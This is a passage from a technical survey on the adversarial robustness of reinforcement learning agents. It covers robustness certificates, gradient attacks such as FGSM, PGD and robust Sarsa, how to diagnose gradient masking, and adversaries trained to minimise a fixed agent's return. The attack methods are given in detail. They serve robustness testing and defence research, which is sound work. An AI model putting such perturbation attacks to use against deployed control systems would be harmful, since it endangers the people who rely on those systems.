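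The rate also counts every step equally, although some steps matter far more than others. Two agents with a rate of 0.98 could therefore differ greatly, depending on which steps make up the other 2%.

### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted a measure of the return itself that doesn't depend on any particular attack. Their rigorous version, the Absolute Worst-Case Reward, uses output bounds to list every action an attacker might be able to induce at each step, follows all of them, and reports the lowest return of any branch. If the agent and the game are both deterministic, this is a true lower bound on W, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

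Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) follows only one branch:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the network's output for each action.
2. Keep every action whose upper bound reaches the highest of the lower bounds.
3. Take the action with the lowest Q-value among those that remain, collect the reward and move to the next state.

GWC is an estimate, not a bound, because it can err in either direction. It can be too high because Q-values ignore future attacks, so GWC may pass over an action that looks harmless but leads to a state where an attacker can do much more damage. It can also be too low, because loose output bounds may admit actions that no real perturbation could induce.

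Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures on a task small enough for the exhaustive search, in which the agent had to score its first point in Freeway within 80 steps. The measures agreed completely at three of the five budgets. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too high in the remaining three. This result is encouraging, but it covers one short task in one game.

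The next table gives their results for full games at 1/255, averaged over 20 episodes. Their certification rate for SA-DQN on RoadRunner, 0.602, is higher than the 0.475 that Zhang and colleagues reported.

| Game | Agent | Return under PGD | GWC | Certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.894 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
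| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.4 | 33.3 | 0.998 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237 | 1,197 | 0.976 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,345 | 0.981 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 44,300 | 0 | 0.602 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,445 | 45,770 | 0.994 |

SA-DQN's return on RoadRunner is 44,300 under PGD, but its GWC is 0. PGD is designed only to make the agent abandon its preferred action, regardless of which action replaces it, so an attack that steers the agent toward particularly bad actions might do far more harm. But the GWC of 0 doesn't prove that such an attack exists, since the bounds may be loose. The agent's worst-case return could be almost anything between 0 and 44,300.

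The gap between an agent's score under attack and its GWC can span the full scoring range. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an undefended agent trained with A3C, another standard algorithm, scored 21 under PGD at both 1/255 and 3/255, but its GWC at 1/255 was −21.

### Certificates from added noise

Randomized smoothing produces certificates without analyzing the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input and combines the network's outputs over many noisy copies. A perturbation that is small compared with σ barely changes the distribution of these copies, so it can't change the combined output much, whatever the network does. The certificate applies only to the smoothed agent, so a certificate for a smoothed RADIAL agent does not cover the original RADIAL agent, which acts without noise.

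Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied this to agents that learn Q-values. Their method averages each action's Q-value over the noisy copies and rescales the averages so that 0 is the lowest value the network can output and 1 the highest. If the best action then has the value p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the agent's choice can't change under any ℓ2 perturbation smaller than the certified radius

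r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.16.

The certified radius in Pong is small compared with the usual attack budget. The Atari agents of Oikarinen and colleagues read one frame at a time instead of four, so a certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of at least 84/255, or 0.33, to cover the standard ℓ∞ test at 1/255. Wu and colleagues found that a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all methods in Pong. Even with σ = 0.03, p₁ = 0.999 and p₂ = 0.001, the radius is only 0.09. Freeway tolerates much more noise, and at σ = 1.0 the same probabilities would give a radius of 3.1.

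Wu and colleagues smoothed agents trained with nine methods. RADIAL had the largest certified radii on Freeway, and the convex version of SA-DQN had the largest on Pong. On Freeway, more noise steadily improved the certificates of these two methods but hardly helped ordinary DQN agents.

They also bound the return in three ways. Suppose the attacker can change each of H observations by up to ε in ℓ2 length:

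- The expectation bound takes the average return with noise but no attack and subtracts √(2/π) · ε√H/σ times the full range of possible returns. With H = 100 and ε = σ/10, it subtracts 80% of that range, which leaves almost no guarantee.
- The percentile bound is tighter. It guarantees that the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without one, where p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ). In the same example, the median under attack is at least the 16th percentile without an attack. If the episode is four times as long, the guarantee falls to about the 2nd percentile.
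- The absolute bound comes from a search through all the action sequences that the certified radii leave open. It requires a deterministic environment.

Wu and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents with PGD, and the returns never fell below the certified bounds. Over a wide range of budgets, the return under attack equaled the absolute bound. At those budgets the worst-case return is known exactly, which neither an attack nor a certificate can establish alone. In Pong, however, the absolute bound was above zero only for small σ and a narrow range of budgets.

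### One budget for the whole episode

CROP's bounds on the return for noisy policies treat the perturbations as a fixed sequence. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives a certificate that also holds against attackers who adapt to what the agent has done so far. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation, and the attacker has a single ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode, which it can save for the decisive moments. If the agent reaches a given return with probability p when nobody attacks it, it still does so under any such attack with probability at least

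Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An agent that wins 95% of its games is thus guaranteed to win at least 74% of them when B = σ, and at least 36% when B = 2σ. The proof shows that the worst possible attack is equivalent to spending the entire budget on one number in the first observation. The paper also constructs a one-step game in which the agent's winning probability falls exactly to the bound, so no better formula can hold for all games. With B = ε√H, the bound is the same as CROP's percentile bound, which therefore also holds against adaptive attackers.

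The paper computed certificates from 10,000 episodes per setting. The smoothed agents' guaranteed average return was higher than the return of undefended agents under an actual attack, both on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and on a version of Pong that ends after one point. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* later used optimization to bound the average return of smoothed agents directly.

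The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, because the formula has to allow for games in which one early perturbation ruins every later reward. In Pong, losing a point has little effect on the next one, so an attacker has to keep adding perturbations. The perturbation budget needed to do the same average damage grows with the square root of the number of points, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate does not.

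Even one point, which takes about 100 steps, is too long to certify at the attack budgets common in other papers. An attacker who changes every pixel of each new frame by 1/255 uses a total ℓ2 budget of 0.33 · √100 = 3.3. To guarantee that an agent with a 95% success rate still wins half the time, σ would have to be 2.0, twice the difference between black and white.

### Attacks on smoothed agents

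The policy smoothing paper also attacked its own agents, and their returns stayed well above the certified minimum. The certificate may have been loose or the attack may have been weak, and the paper leaves the question open.

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, showed how much a weak attack can make a defense look more robust than it is. Ordinary PGD follows the network's gradient at a single noise-free observation, but a smoothed agent chooses its action from many noisy ones. Their Smoothed Attack adds the same kind of noise before computing the gradient and targets the action that the smoothed agent prefers. They tested it on S-DQN, their own smoothed agent, which uses a network to denoise each noisy observation first. The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness steps.

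| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | PGD with Smoothed Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

On Freeway, an evaluator who used only ordinary PGD would have concluded that the attack barely affected S-DQN. The new objective made less difference for PA-AD, the learned adversary that PA-ATLA uses in training. PA-AD lowered the Freeway return to 19.8 in its original form and to 13.0 with the new objective. For smoothed PPO agents, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of attack.

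These results are consistent with S-DQN's certificates. Changing every pixel of a single frame by 0.05 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.2. S-DQN's certified radius depends on the share of noisy copies that vote for each action. Even if 99.9% of the copies voted for the same action, the noise level σ would have to be about 1.4 to certify a radius that large.

Sun and colleagues found a weakness in CROP's certificates. To rescale the Q-values, CROP needs the network's lowest and highest possible outputs, which it estimates from a sample of states. In their example, the two best actions have average Q-values of 3 and −3, σ is 0.1 and there are 100 noisy copies. If the Q-values range from −10 to 10, the certified radius is 0.007. If CROP instead estimates a range of −3.5 to 3.5 from its sample, the formula gives 0.086, twelve times as much. An estimated range that is too narrow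 can therefore produce a false certificate. S-DQN avoids this problem because it counts votes, which always lie between 0 and 1.

Noise also hurts performance. When Sun and colleagues smoothed existing agents without retraining them, the average normalized return without an attack fell from 0.926 to 0.310 for RADIAL-DQN and from 0.949 to 0.345 for SA-DQN. Robust PPO agents lost much less. These drops probably overstate the loss from policy smoothing as originally proposed, which also added noise during training.

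### What a successful attack can show

A sound certificate rules out every attack in its set, whether the perturbation comes from the victim's gradients, a learned adversary or a surrogate network. For the convex version of SA-DQN in Pong, for example, a transferred perturbation within 1/255 can't change any of the actions that Zhang and colleagues certified. If an attack on a certified agent succeeds, the tester should therefore start by finding the first action that changed.

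- **Was the perturbation inside the certified set?** The tester has to measure it in the certificate's own norm and add up the whole episode if the budget covers the whole episode. An ℓ∞ attack can easily exceed an ℓ2 certificate, as the attack on S-DQN did.
- **Did that state have a certificate?** A certification rate of 0.98 permits an attack on the other 2% of actions, and everything after the first changed action may take place in states that nobody has checked.
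- **Is the certificate wrong?** If the state was certified and the perturbation was inside the set, the fault must lie in the proof, the code or an estimated quantity such as CROP's range of Q-values.

Certificates from smoothing rest on random samples and hold only with a stated confidence. At 95% confidence per state, as many as 50 of 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average even if the method is sound. The agent also picks its action from a finite number of noisy copies, so the action can occasionally change by chance. A single successful attack therefore proves little, and the tester should repeat it with fresh noise and more copies.

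A tester learns nothing new from a failed attack on a fully certified agent, because the certificate already guaranteed that the attack would fail. Black-box attacks are most informative for agents that earn high returns under gradient attack but have no certificates, such as the gradient-trained SA-DQN agent in Pong.

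## Gradient attacks and the signs of gradient masking

A gradient attack uses gradients to search B(s) for the observation that most increases an objective, such as the change in the agent's action. Gradient masking makes this search fail. An attack can also fail because its objective has little to do with the return. The agent's score under attack looks equally good in both cases.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied the two parts separately on four agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Objectives targeting the agents' value estimates or internal model could do as much damage as those targeting their actions.

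### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and takes one step:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s)),

where L is the objective. For a DQN agent, testers usually treat the Q-values as a classifier's scores and convert them into probabilities. They then set L = −log p(a\*), which rises as the preferred action a\* becomes less likely. Every pixel moves up or down by the full ε.

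Suppose a game frame has 7,056 pixels, and each can shift the gap between two Q-values by 0.05 per unit of brightness. Changing one pixel by 1/255 shifts the gap by only 0.0002. FGSM changes every pixel by this amount in whichever direction narrows the gap, for a total shift of 7,056 · 0.05/255 ≈ 1.4. If each pixel instead changes by 1/255 in a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel out, and the typical total is smaller by a factor of √7,056 = 84, or about 0.016.

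If the network were linear, FGSM would be the best possible attack within an ℓ∞ budget. Real networks are not, so the gradient at s may point the wrong way a short distance from s. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes K smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

ŝₖ₊₁ = proj[ŝₖ + η · sign(∇L(ŝₖ))].

For an ℓ2 budget, PGD replaces the sign with the gradient divided by its length.

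Zhang and colleagues describe a step size of η = ε/K as typical for attacks on DQN agents. This keeps the result inside B(s) automatically, but a pixel reaches its limit only if all K steps move it in the same direction. If seven of ten steps raise a pixel and three lower it, the pixel changes by only 0.4ε. Fifty steps of ε/50 have the same weakness, so a tester who adds steps should not shrink them in proportion.

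### Objectives for control policies

An attack on a robot's controller has no single preferred action to make less likely. The critic attack instead looks for the observation that triggers the worst action, according to a learned Q-function:

minimize Q(s, π(ŝ)) over ŝ in B(s).

The first argument stays at the true state s because the attack does not move the robot. An earlier version of the attack followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which also rewards observations that merely look bad. Zhang and colleagues found that their corrected version worked better. By the chain rule, its gradient is the product of two factors:

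∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂ŝ.

The critic supplies ∂Q/∂a and the policy supplies ∂π/∂ŝ. If either is zero or misleading, the attack fails.

PPO doesn't learn a Q-function, so for PPO agents Zhang and colleagues instead minimized the state value V(ŝ), the same flawed objective that early adversarial training used. Their agents had separate value and policy networks, so the gradient of V(ŝ) didn't pass through the policy.

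The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. It searches for the observation ŝ that maximizes SA-PPO's penalty, the squared distance between the mean actions μ(ŝ) and μ(s), scaled by the policy's covariance. Because the penalty ignores rewards, the attack selects a large, harmless change in torque over a small, disastrous one.

The robust Sarsa (RS) attack trains a new critic for the finished agent. The tester freezes the policy, records episodes and fits a Q-function by minimizing

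Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first sum is the usual training loss for the value of a fixed policy. The second penalizes a critic whose estimate changes sharply when the action barely changes, because the slope of such a critic is a poor guide to which actions are really worse. The tester then runs the critic attack with the new Q-function. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ for each agent and kept the critic that lowered the return the most. They also combined RS with MAD by minimizing a weighted sum of the two objectives.

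### A policy that rounds its input

A small example shows how masking works. A policy reads one number, rounds it to the nearest 0.1, and picks "left" if the result is 0.5 or less and "right" otherwise. The true observation is s = 0.52 and the budget is ε = 0.075, so the attacker can show the policy any value in B(s), which runs from 0.445 to 0.595. The values above 0.55, which make up 30% of B(s), round to 0.6 and flip the action.

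The policy's output is constant for inputs near 0.52, so its gradient there is zero. Neither FGSM nor PGD changes the input, however many steps PGD takes. Even with a perturbation budget of 10, the policy would seem perfectly robust to both attacks.

Now suppose the attacker trains a surrogate that learns the same behavior without rounding. Its probability of going right rises smoothly as the input grows, so its gradient is positive. One FGSM step on the surrogate changes the input to 0.52 + 0.075 = 0.595. The victim rounds this to 0.6 and goes right.

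The attack succeeded even though the attacker knew less about the victim, but access to the victim's weights would also have been enough for an attack to succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attack such defenses by running the network unchanged but replacing the operation that masks the gradient with a smooth one when they compute the gradient. If the replacement for rounding simply returns its input, the attacker gets a useful gradient from the victim itself and again reaches 0.595.

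With ε = 0.02, the attacker can show only values from 0.50 to 0.54. None of them flips the action, so the policy is robust at this budget. FGSM on the victim gives the same result at both budgets, so distinguishing the two cases requires another kind of search.

The phrase "gradient-masked" also has an unrelated meaning. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attack that learns which sensor readings to perturb most. The "mask" is a set of weights on the readings and does not hide gradients.

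### How masking came to light in image classifiers

Few networks round their inputs, but training can produce a similar effect. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and other colleagues had earlier trained against one-step attacks. Such training can lower its loss in two ways. It can make the network robust, or it can curve the loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step no longer finds the harmful perturbations.

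This network had learned to curve its loss surface so that one-step attacks using its own gradients were weak. Such an attack caused an error rate of 26.6%, while perturbations from a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. Perturbations computed from the defended network also did little harm to other classifiers.

The defended version's gradients were longer on average than the undefended version's (0.17 compared with 0.10). But the directions of its one-step and multi-step perturbations were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02, down from 0.13. A tester who looks only for vanishing gradients would miss this kind of masking.

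The versions of SA-PPO and SA-DQN that search by gradient have the same loophole, though their repeated steps make the search harder to fool than a single step would.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations without a useful gradient, some added randomness, and others ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks within each paper's threat model broke six of the seven completely and one partially, and reduced four of them to 0% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that adversarial training with PGD masked gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

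They list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do more damage than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The rounding policy shows at least three of these signs. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may be incomplete, so an agent with none of them could still have masked gradients.

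Signs of gradient masking are harder to interpret for agents than for classifiers. In classification, the attacks being compared are usually all designed to cause errors, and the score counts errors. An agent is scored by its return, but the attacks may optimize quite different objectives. Random noise can therefore lower the return more than a gradient attack does, simply because the gradient attack optimized the wrong objective.

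### Where gradients fail in reinforcement learning

A poor critic can make an attack fail even when the policy's own gradients work well. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the RS attack with and without the second sum in the critic's loss, keeping the agent and the rest of the attack the same.

| Agent | Ordinary Sarsa critic | Robust Sarsa critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,757 | 779 |
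| Hopper, SA-PPO (SGLD) | 3,643 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO (SGLD) | 4,777 | 2,606 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 716 | 1,036 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO (convex) | 6,241 | 4,707 |
| InvertedPendulum, DDPG | 1,000 | 92 |

SA-PPO on Hopper seemed immune to the attack that used the ordinary critic, but it lost more than half its return to the one that used the robust critic. (The paper gives the budget for these Hopper runs as 0.05 in one place and 0.075 in another.) Both versions of the attack computed gradients through the same policy, so those gradients must still have been able to reveal some harmful perturbations. On Humanoid, however, the ordinary critic did more damage to the undefended PPO agent than the robust critic did.

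The last row is the most striking because that agent had no defense. InvertedPendulum is a simple task in which the agent balances a pole, and 1,000 is a perfect score. The agent also scored 1,000 under random noise, MAD, the critic attack with its own Q-function, and the combined RS and MAD attack. An evaluator who left out the standalone RS attack would have concluded that this undefended agent was perfectly robust.

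Saturated action probabilities can also stop an attack. If there are only two actions and the preferred one's logit is higher by g, the gradient of −log p(a\*) contains the factor 1/(1 + eᵍ), which is 0.12 at g = 2 and about 2 · 10⁻⁹ at g = 20. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still work when the gradient is tiny. But at g = 110, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the factor to zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Attacking g directly avoids this problem because its gradient doesn't contain the factor.

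The MAD objective, like the SA-PPO penalty, has a zero gradient at ŝ = s. If a tester starts PGD there, it stays at the true observation, and the tester reports the unattacked return as the return under attack, even for an undefended agent. MAD therefore needs a random start or the added noise of SGLD, which Zhang and colleagues used. Tramèr and colleagues found that a small random step before the gradient step also made one-step attacks on image classifiers much stronger, both with and without adversarial training.

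### The SA-PPO results

Zhang and colleagues attacked each PPO agent in five ways. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for undefended PPO and for the SA-PPO agents trained with SGLD. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two robots.

| Attack | Hopper, SA-PPO | Walker2d, PPO | Walker2d, SA-PPO | Humanoid, PPO | Humanoid, SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,523 | 4,620 | 4,912 | 5,271 | 6,624 |
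| Critic, using V(ŝ) | 3,666 | 4,589 | 5,019 | 5,495 | 6,587 |
| Random noise | 3,080 | 4,480 | 4,895 | 5,648 | 6,614 |
| MAD | 2,997 | 4,469 | 4,756 | 1,140 | 6,586 |
| RS | 1,403 | 914 | 2,606 | 1,036 | 6,201 |
| RS and MAD | 1,415 | 927 | 2,468 | 884 | 6,074 |

On Hopper, random noise did more damage than the critic attack, which left the return slightly higher than no attack did. The gap between noise and the critic attack was almost 600 points, more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This pattern looks like a textbook warning sign of gradient masking.

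But the critic attack was unreliable against undefended agents too. It cut PPO's return on Hopper from 3,168 to 1,799, but reduced it by less than 1% on Walker2d and not at all on Humanoid. A defense could not have caused those two failures. The more likely reason is the attack's objective, V(ŝ), whose gradient contains no information about how the policy will react. RS, which does follow the policy's gradients, lowered SA-PPO's return on Hopper to 1,403. The critic attack's failure against that agent is therefore no evidence that the policy masks its gradients.

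This doesn't rule out gradient masking in the policy. RS may have missed even more damaging observations, and a learned adversary, which plans over whole episodes, may find them.

The MAD result on Hopper is harder to interpret. The agent's reward under MAD, 2,997, is indistinguishable from its reward under random noise, given the spread between episodes. MAD uses the same objective and the same kind of search as this agent's training. The agent's actions may be stable, in which case RS succeeded by finding small changes in action that do a lot of harm. Or there may be large changes in action that SGLD misses. A tester could measure how far the perturbations that RS found move the action. If they move it further than MAD's perturbations do, MAD's search has not maximized its objective.

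On Humanoid, the SA-PPO agent trained with SGLD kept more than 91% of its return under every attack, while the return of the agent trained with convex relaxation fell to 4,690. The convex version also did worse under the strongest attack on Hopper (1,224 against 1,403) and Walker2d (2,076 against 2,468). Masking in the SGLD agents could produce this pattern, since convex relaxation bounds the true maximum and so does not reward misleading gradients. But these returns cannot show whether masking is the cause, because loose bounds may also make the convex agents worse, and two training runs can differ this much by chance.

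### Tests with the same objective

To tell masking from a poor objective, the tester should keep the objective fixed and change only the search. Recorded observations are best for this. During a full episode, two attacks soon lead the agent into different states, and the comparison is no longer fair. At the same state, with the same B(s) and the same objective, the tester can try the following:

- More steps. The objective should rise and then level off. If 50 well-sized steps do worse than one, the gradients are misleading the search.
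- Restarts from random points in B(s). If a few starts do far better than the rest, the search often gets stuck, and more starts may find something worse still.
- A larger ε. The larger set contains the smaller one, so the best value of the objective can't fall. If the attacker may show any observation at all, the attack should be able to trigger any action that the policy ever takes.
- A search without gradients. The simplest version draws many random points from B(s) and keeps the best. Square Attack, a method for images, repeatedly changes randomly chosen square regions within the budget.

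If a gradient-free search finds a clearly better value of the attack objective than PGD does with many steps and restarts, the victim's gradients are masked. If all the searches reach similar values but an attack with a different objective lowers the return much further, the earlier attacks were weak because of their objective.

Random sampling gives strong evidence when it finds a harmful perturbation, but only weak evidence when it doesn't. In the rounding example, ten random points would miss the harmful region only 3% of the time. But suppose a policy for Hopper changes its action only when all 11 sensor readings lie in the top 30% of their ranges. A random point then changes the action with probability 0.3¹¹, or about one in 560,000, so even 100,000 samples would probably miss the harmful region. Random sampling is even weaker on Atari frames, which have thousands of pixels.

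Zhang and colleagues ran one such test, a 50-step PGD attack on SA-DQN, but only on the convex version, whose certificates already ruled out many attacks. The version trained with PGD has no certificates and is more likely to have gradients that mislead PGD, yet they attacked it with only ten steps.

### Does reinforcement learning itself mask gradients?

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée et al., 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a network resistant to gradient attacks without any defense. The networks are image classifiers, not control policies. During training, the classifier receives an image, picks a class as its action and earns a reward of 1 if the class is correct. Half the time, it picks the class at random.

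They compared this with ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10. The figures are the percentage accuracy of a six-layer network. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Attack | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 7 | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.4 | 15.8 |
| APGD-CE | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Square Attack | 11.6 | 12.0 |
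| ℓ2 PGD computed on the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 |

The advantage of 51 points under ℓ2 PGD shrinks to less than three under every other attack. The transferred perturbations give the clearest comparison because they used the same kind of attack and the same budget. They left the reinforcement-trained network with 8.3% accuracy, compared with 55.8% when PGD used that network's own gradients. Harmful perturbations therefore existed for most images, but PGD missed many of them, an instance of what Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking.

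Zou and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients during the attack. It was about 0.8 for the supervised network, so the gradients pointed in similar directions. For the reinforcement-trained network it was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. PGD took 250 steps of length 0.3. If the steps all point the same way, the attack reaches its limit of 7 after 24 steps. If their directions are unrelated, it typically ends only 0.3 · √250 ≈ 4.7 from its starting point after all 250 steps, and if they oppose each other, it ends even closer.

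The ℓ2 attack may have been weak in general. A budget of 7 lets it change each of an image's 3,072 values by about 32 brightness steps on average, yet ResNet-18, a larger supervised network with no defense, kept 46% accuracy. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the smoother representations of deeper networks. But adversarial training lowered that network's accuracy under attack to 28%, which is hard to explain if the attack measured robustness properly.

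They recognize that reinforcement learning alone leaves the network vulnerable, but still present the disrupted gradients as a useful layer of defense. As evidence, they combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training, and the resulting network kept 36.3% accuracy under APGD-CE, compared with 24.9% for supervised adversarial training. It also did better against Square Attack and transferred perturbations, so gradient masking can't explain the whole gain. But the reinforcement-trained networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the supervised ones for 100, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the extra training.

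There is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't block gradient attacks on control policies. PGD took an undefended DQN agent in Pong from the best possible score to the worst, and RS cut the return of undefended PPO on Hopper by about three quarters. But those attacks used ℓ∞ budgets, under which the effect that Zou and colleagues describe nearly disappears in their experiments. A tester who attacks a control policy under an ℓ2 budget should therefore also record the similarity of successive gradients. If it is near or below zero from the first steps, PGD is probably wandering, and a high return under that attack is little evidence that the agent is robust.

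## Adversaries trained against the finished agent

A gradient attack on observations usually chooses each false observation separately. To force the lowest return over a whole episode, an attacker has to plan ahead, because an error that looks harmless now may lead to a position where the next error is fatal. Reinforcement learning finds such plans, so testers can train an attacker with the same algorithms that trained the agent.

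### The worst attacker is an optimal policy

When training ends, the victim's policy π stops changing. From then on, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state s, and its own "action" is the observation ŝ that it shows the victim. The next state is s′ with probability

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a).

This combines the victim's reaction to ŝ with the environment's reaction to the victim. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, and a large penalty for any ŝ outside B(s) keeps the attacker within its budget. For the car that plans its route from GPS readings, reporting 10.2 meters is an attacker's action that leads from the 9.5-meter state to a crash.

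These parts form an ordinary Markov decision process, which under mild conditions has a policy that is best from every state. A fixed victim therefore has a strongest attacker, although an SA-MDP need not have a best defense. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used this result to build a practical attack, which later papers call SA-RL.

The argument assumes that the victim's action depends only on the current observation. If the victim has a memory, its action also depends on earlier observations, so an attacker that sees only s lacks information it needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the adversary an LSTM whenever the victim had one.

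SA-RL trains the same kind of adversary as ATLA, one that reads the true state s and outputs a change Δ to the victim's observation, but keeps the victim fixed. At each step, the adversary stores s, Δ, the next state s′ and its own reward −r, where r is the victim's reward. After each batch of steps, PPO updates the adversary's network. Training doesn't use the victim's gradients or actions, so the attacker needs only the true state, the victim's reward and the ability to alter what the victim sees.

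The attack also needs a lot of training against the victim. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings and reported the agent's lowest return against any of them. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained an SA-RL adversary for 2 million steps on most robots and 5 million on Ant. At that rate, a hundred adversaries need at least 200 million steps with the victim.

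Testers need to try many settings when they train an adversary. Sun and colleagues ran SA-RL with 216 settings against an undefended Walker2d agent, which had a return of 4,472 without an attack. Most settings left the return between 4,000 and 4,500, and only one lowered it to between 1,000 and 2,000. A tester who trained a single adversary would probably have concluded that the undefended agent was robust.

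### SA-PPO and ATLA under the learned attack

The table gives returns from the 2021 paper, averaged over 50 episodes. RS is the robust Sarsa attack, the strongest of the earlier gradient attacks.

| Robot | PPO: none | PPO: RS | PPO: SA-RL | SA-PPO: none | SA-PPO: RS | SA-PPO: SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
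| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

RS makes the undefended Ant and HalfCheetah stop, which leaves them with a small positive return. The learned adversary plans ahead, so it can make them run backward, which gives them negative returns.

Against SA-PPO, the learned attack (SA-RL) lowered the return by about 900 points more than RS did on both Walker2d and Ant. On Hopper, the two attacks did about equally well, since the difference of 54 points is smaller than the standard error of about 110. The comparison also favors SA-RL, because Zhang and colleagues took the best of at least 100 learned adversaries but the best of only 30 critics for RS.

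Another agent was trained under the older critic attack, which follows the gradient of a value estimate. On Hopper, that attack lowered its return only from 2,755 to 2,681. The RS attack lowered it to 1,219 and the learned adversary to 291, less than half of the undefended agent's return against the same adversary.

On Ant, SA-RL was the strongest of six attacks against ATLA without memory, cutting its score from 4,894 to 33 even though ATLA agents train against a similar learned adversary. Adding an LSTM raised the worst score under attack to 716, and adding the SA penalty on changes in action raised it to 3,765. SA-PPO, which uses the penalty but has no memory and does not train against an adversary, had a worst score of 2,511. Most of ATLA's robustness on this robot, which has 111 sensor readings, therefore seems to come from the penalty.

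A learned adversary can also miss the worst attack. In 5 of the 28 combinations of robot and agent that Zhang and colleagues tested, RS did more damage than the best of the learned adversaries. Four of the five agents had trained with ATLA, which may have taught them to withstand learned adversaries in particular. An ATLA agent with memory and the SA penalty scored 3,663 on Walker2d under SA-RL but 3,239 under RS. The score under SA-RL is only an upper bound on W, the lowest return that any attacker can force, even after hundreds of attempts.

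### Why attacks that choose one step at a time fall short

Sun and colleagues divide the earlier attacks into four types by their objective: making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely, minimizing the Q-value, and maximizing the change in the policy. For each type, they construct a small decision problem in which an attacker can optimize the objective perfectly and still miss the most damaging attack.

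In their first construction, a robot comes to a fork, where it can take a bridge or a road worth 5 points. On the bridge, the right step earns 10 points and the wrong step earns 0. The robot chooses the bridge with probability 0.5 and then takes the right step with probability 0.8. Without an attack, the bridge is worth 8 points on average, and the robot's expected return is 6.5.

Suppose an attacker can shift each of these probabilities by up to 0.4. An attack that makes the best action less likely steers the robot away from the bridge, because without an attack the bridge is worth 8 and the alternative is worth 5. The robot then takes the bridge with probability 0.1 and steps correctly on it with probability 0.4, for an expected return of 0.1 · 4 + 0.9 · 5 = 4.9. An attacker that plans ahead takes into account that it can also attack the robot on the bridge, which reduces the bridge's value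 to 4. It therefore steers the robot toward the bridge, and the expected return falls to 0.9 · 4 + 0.1 · 5 = 4.1.

RS would make the same mistake as the first attack. It learns its Q-function from episodes without an attack, so it also values the bridge at 8. This example has no neural network, so gradient masking can't explain the failure.

### PA-AD: planning with gradients

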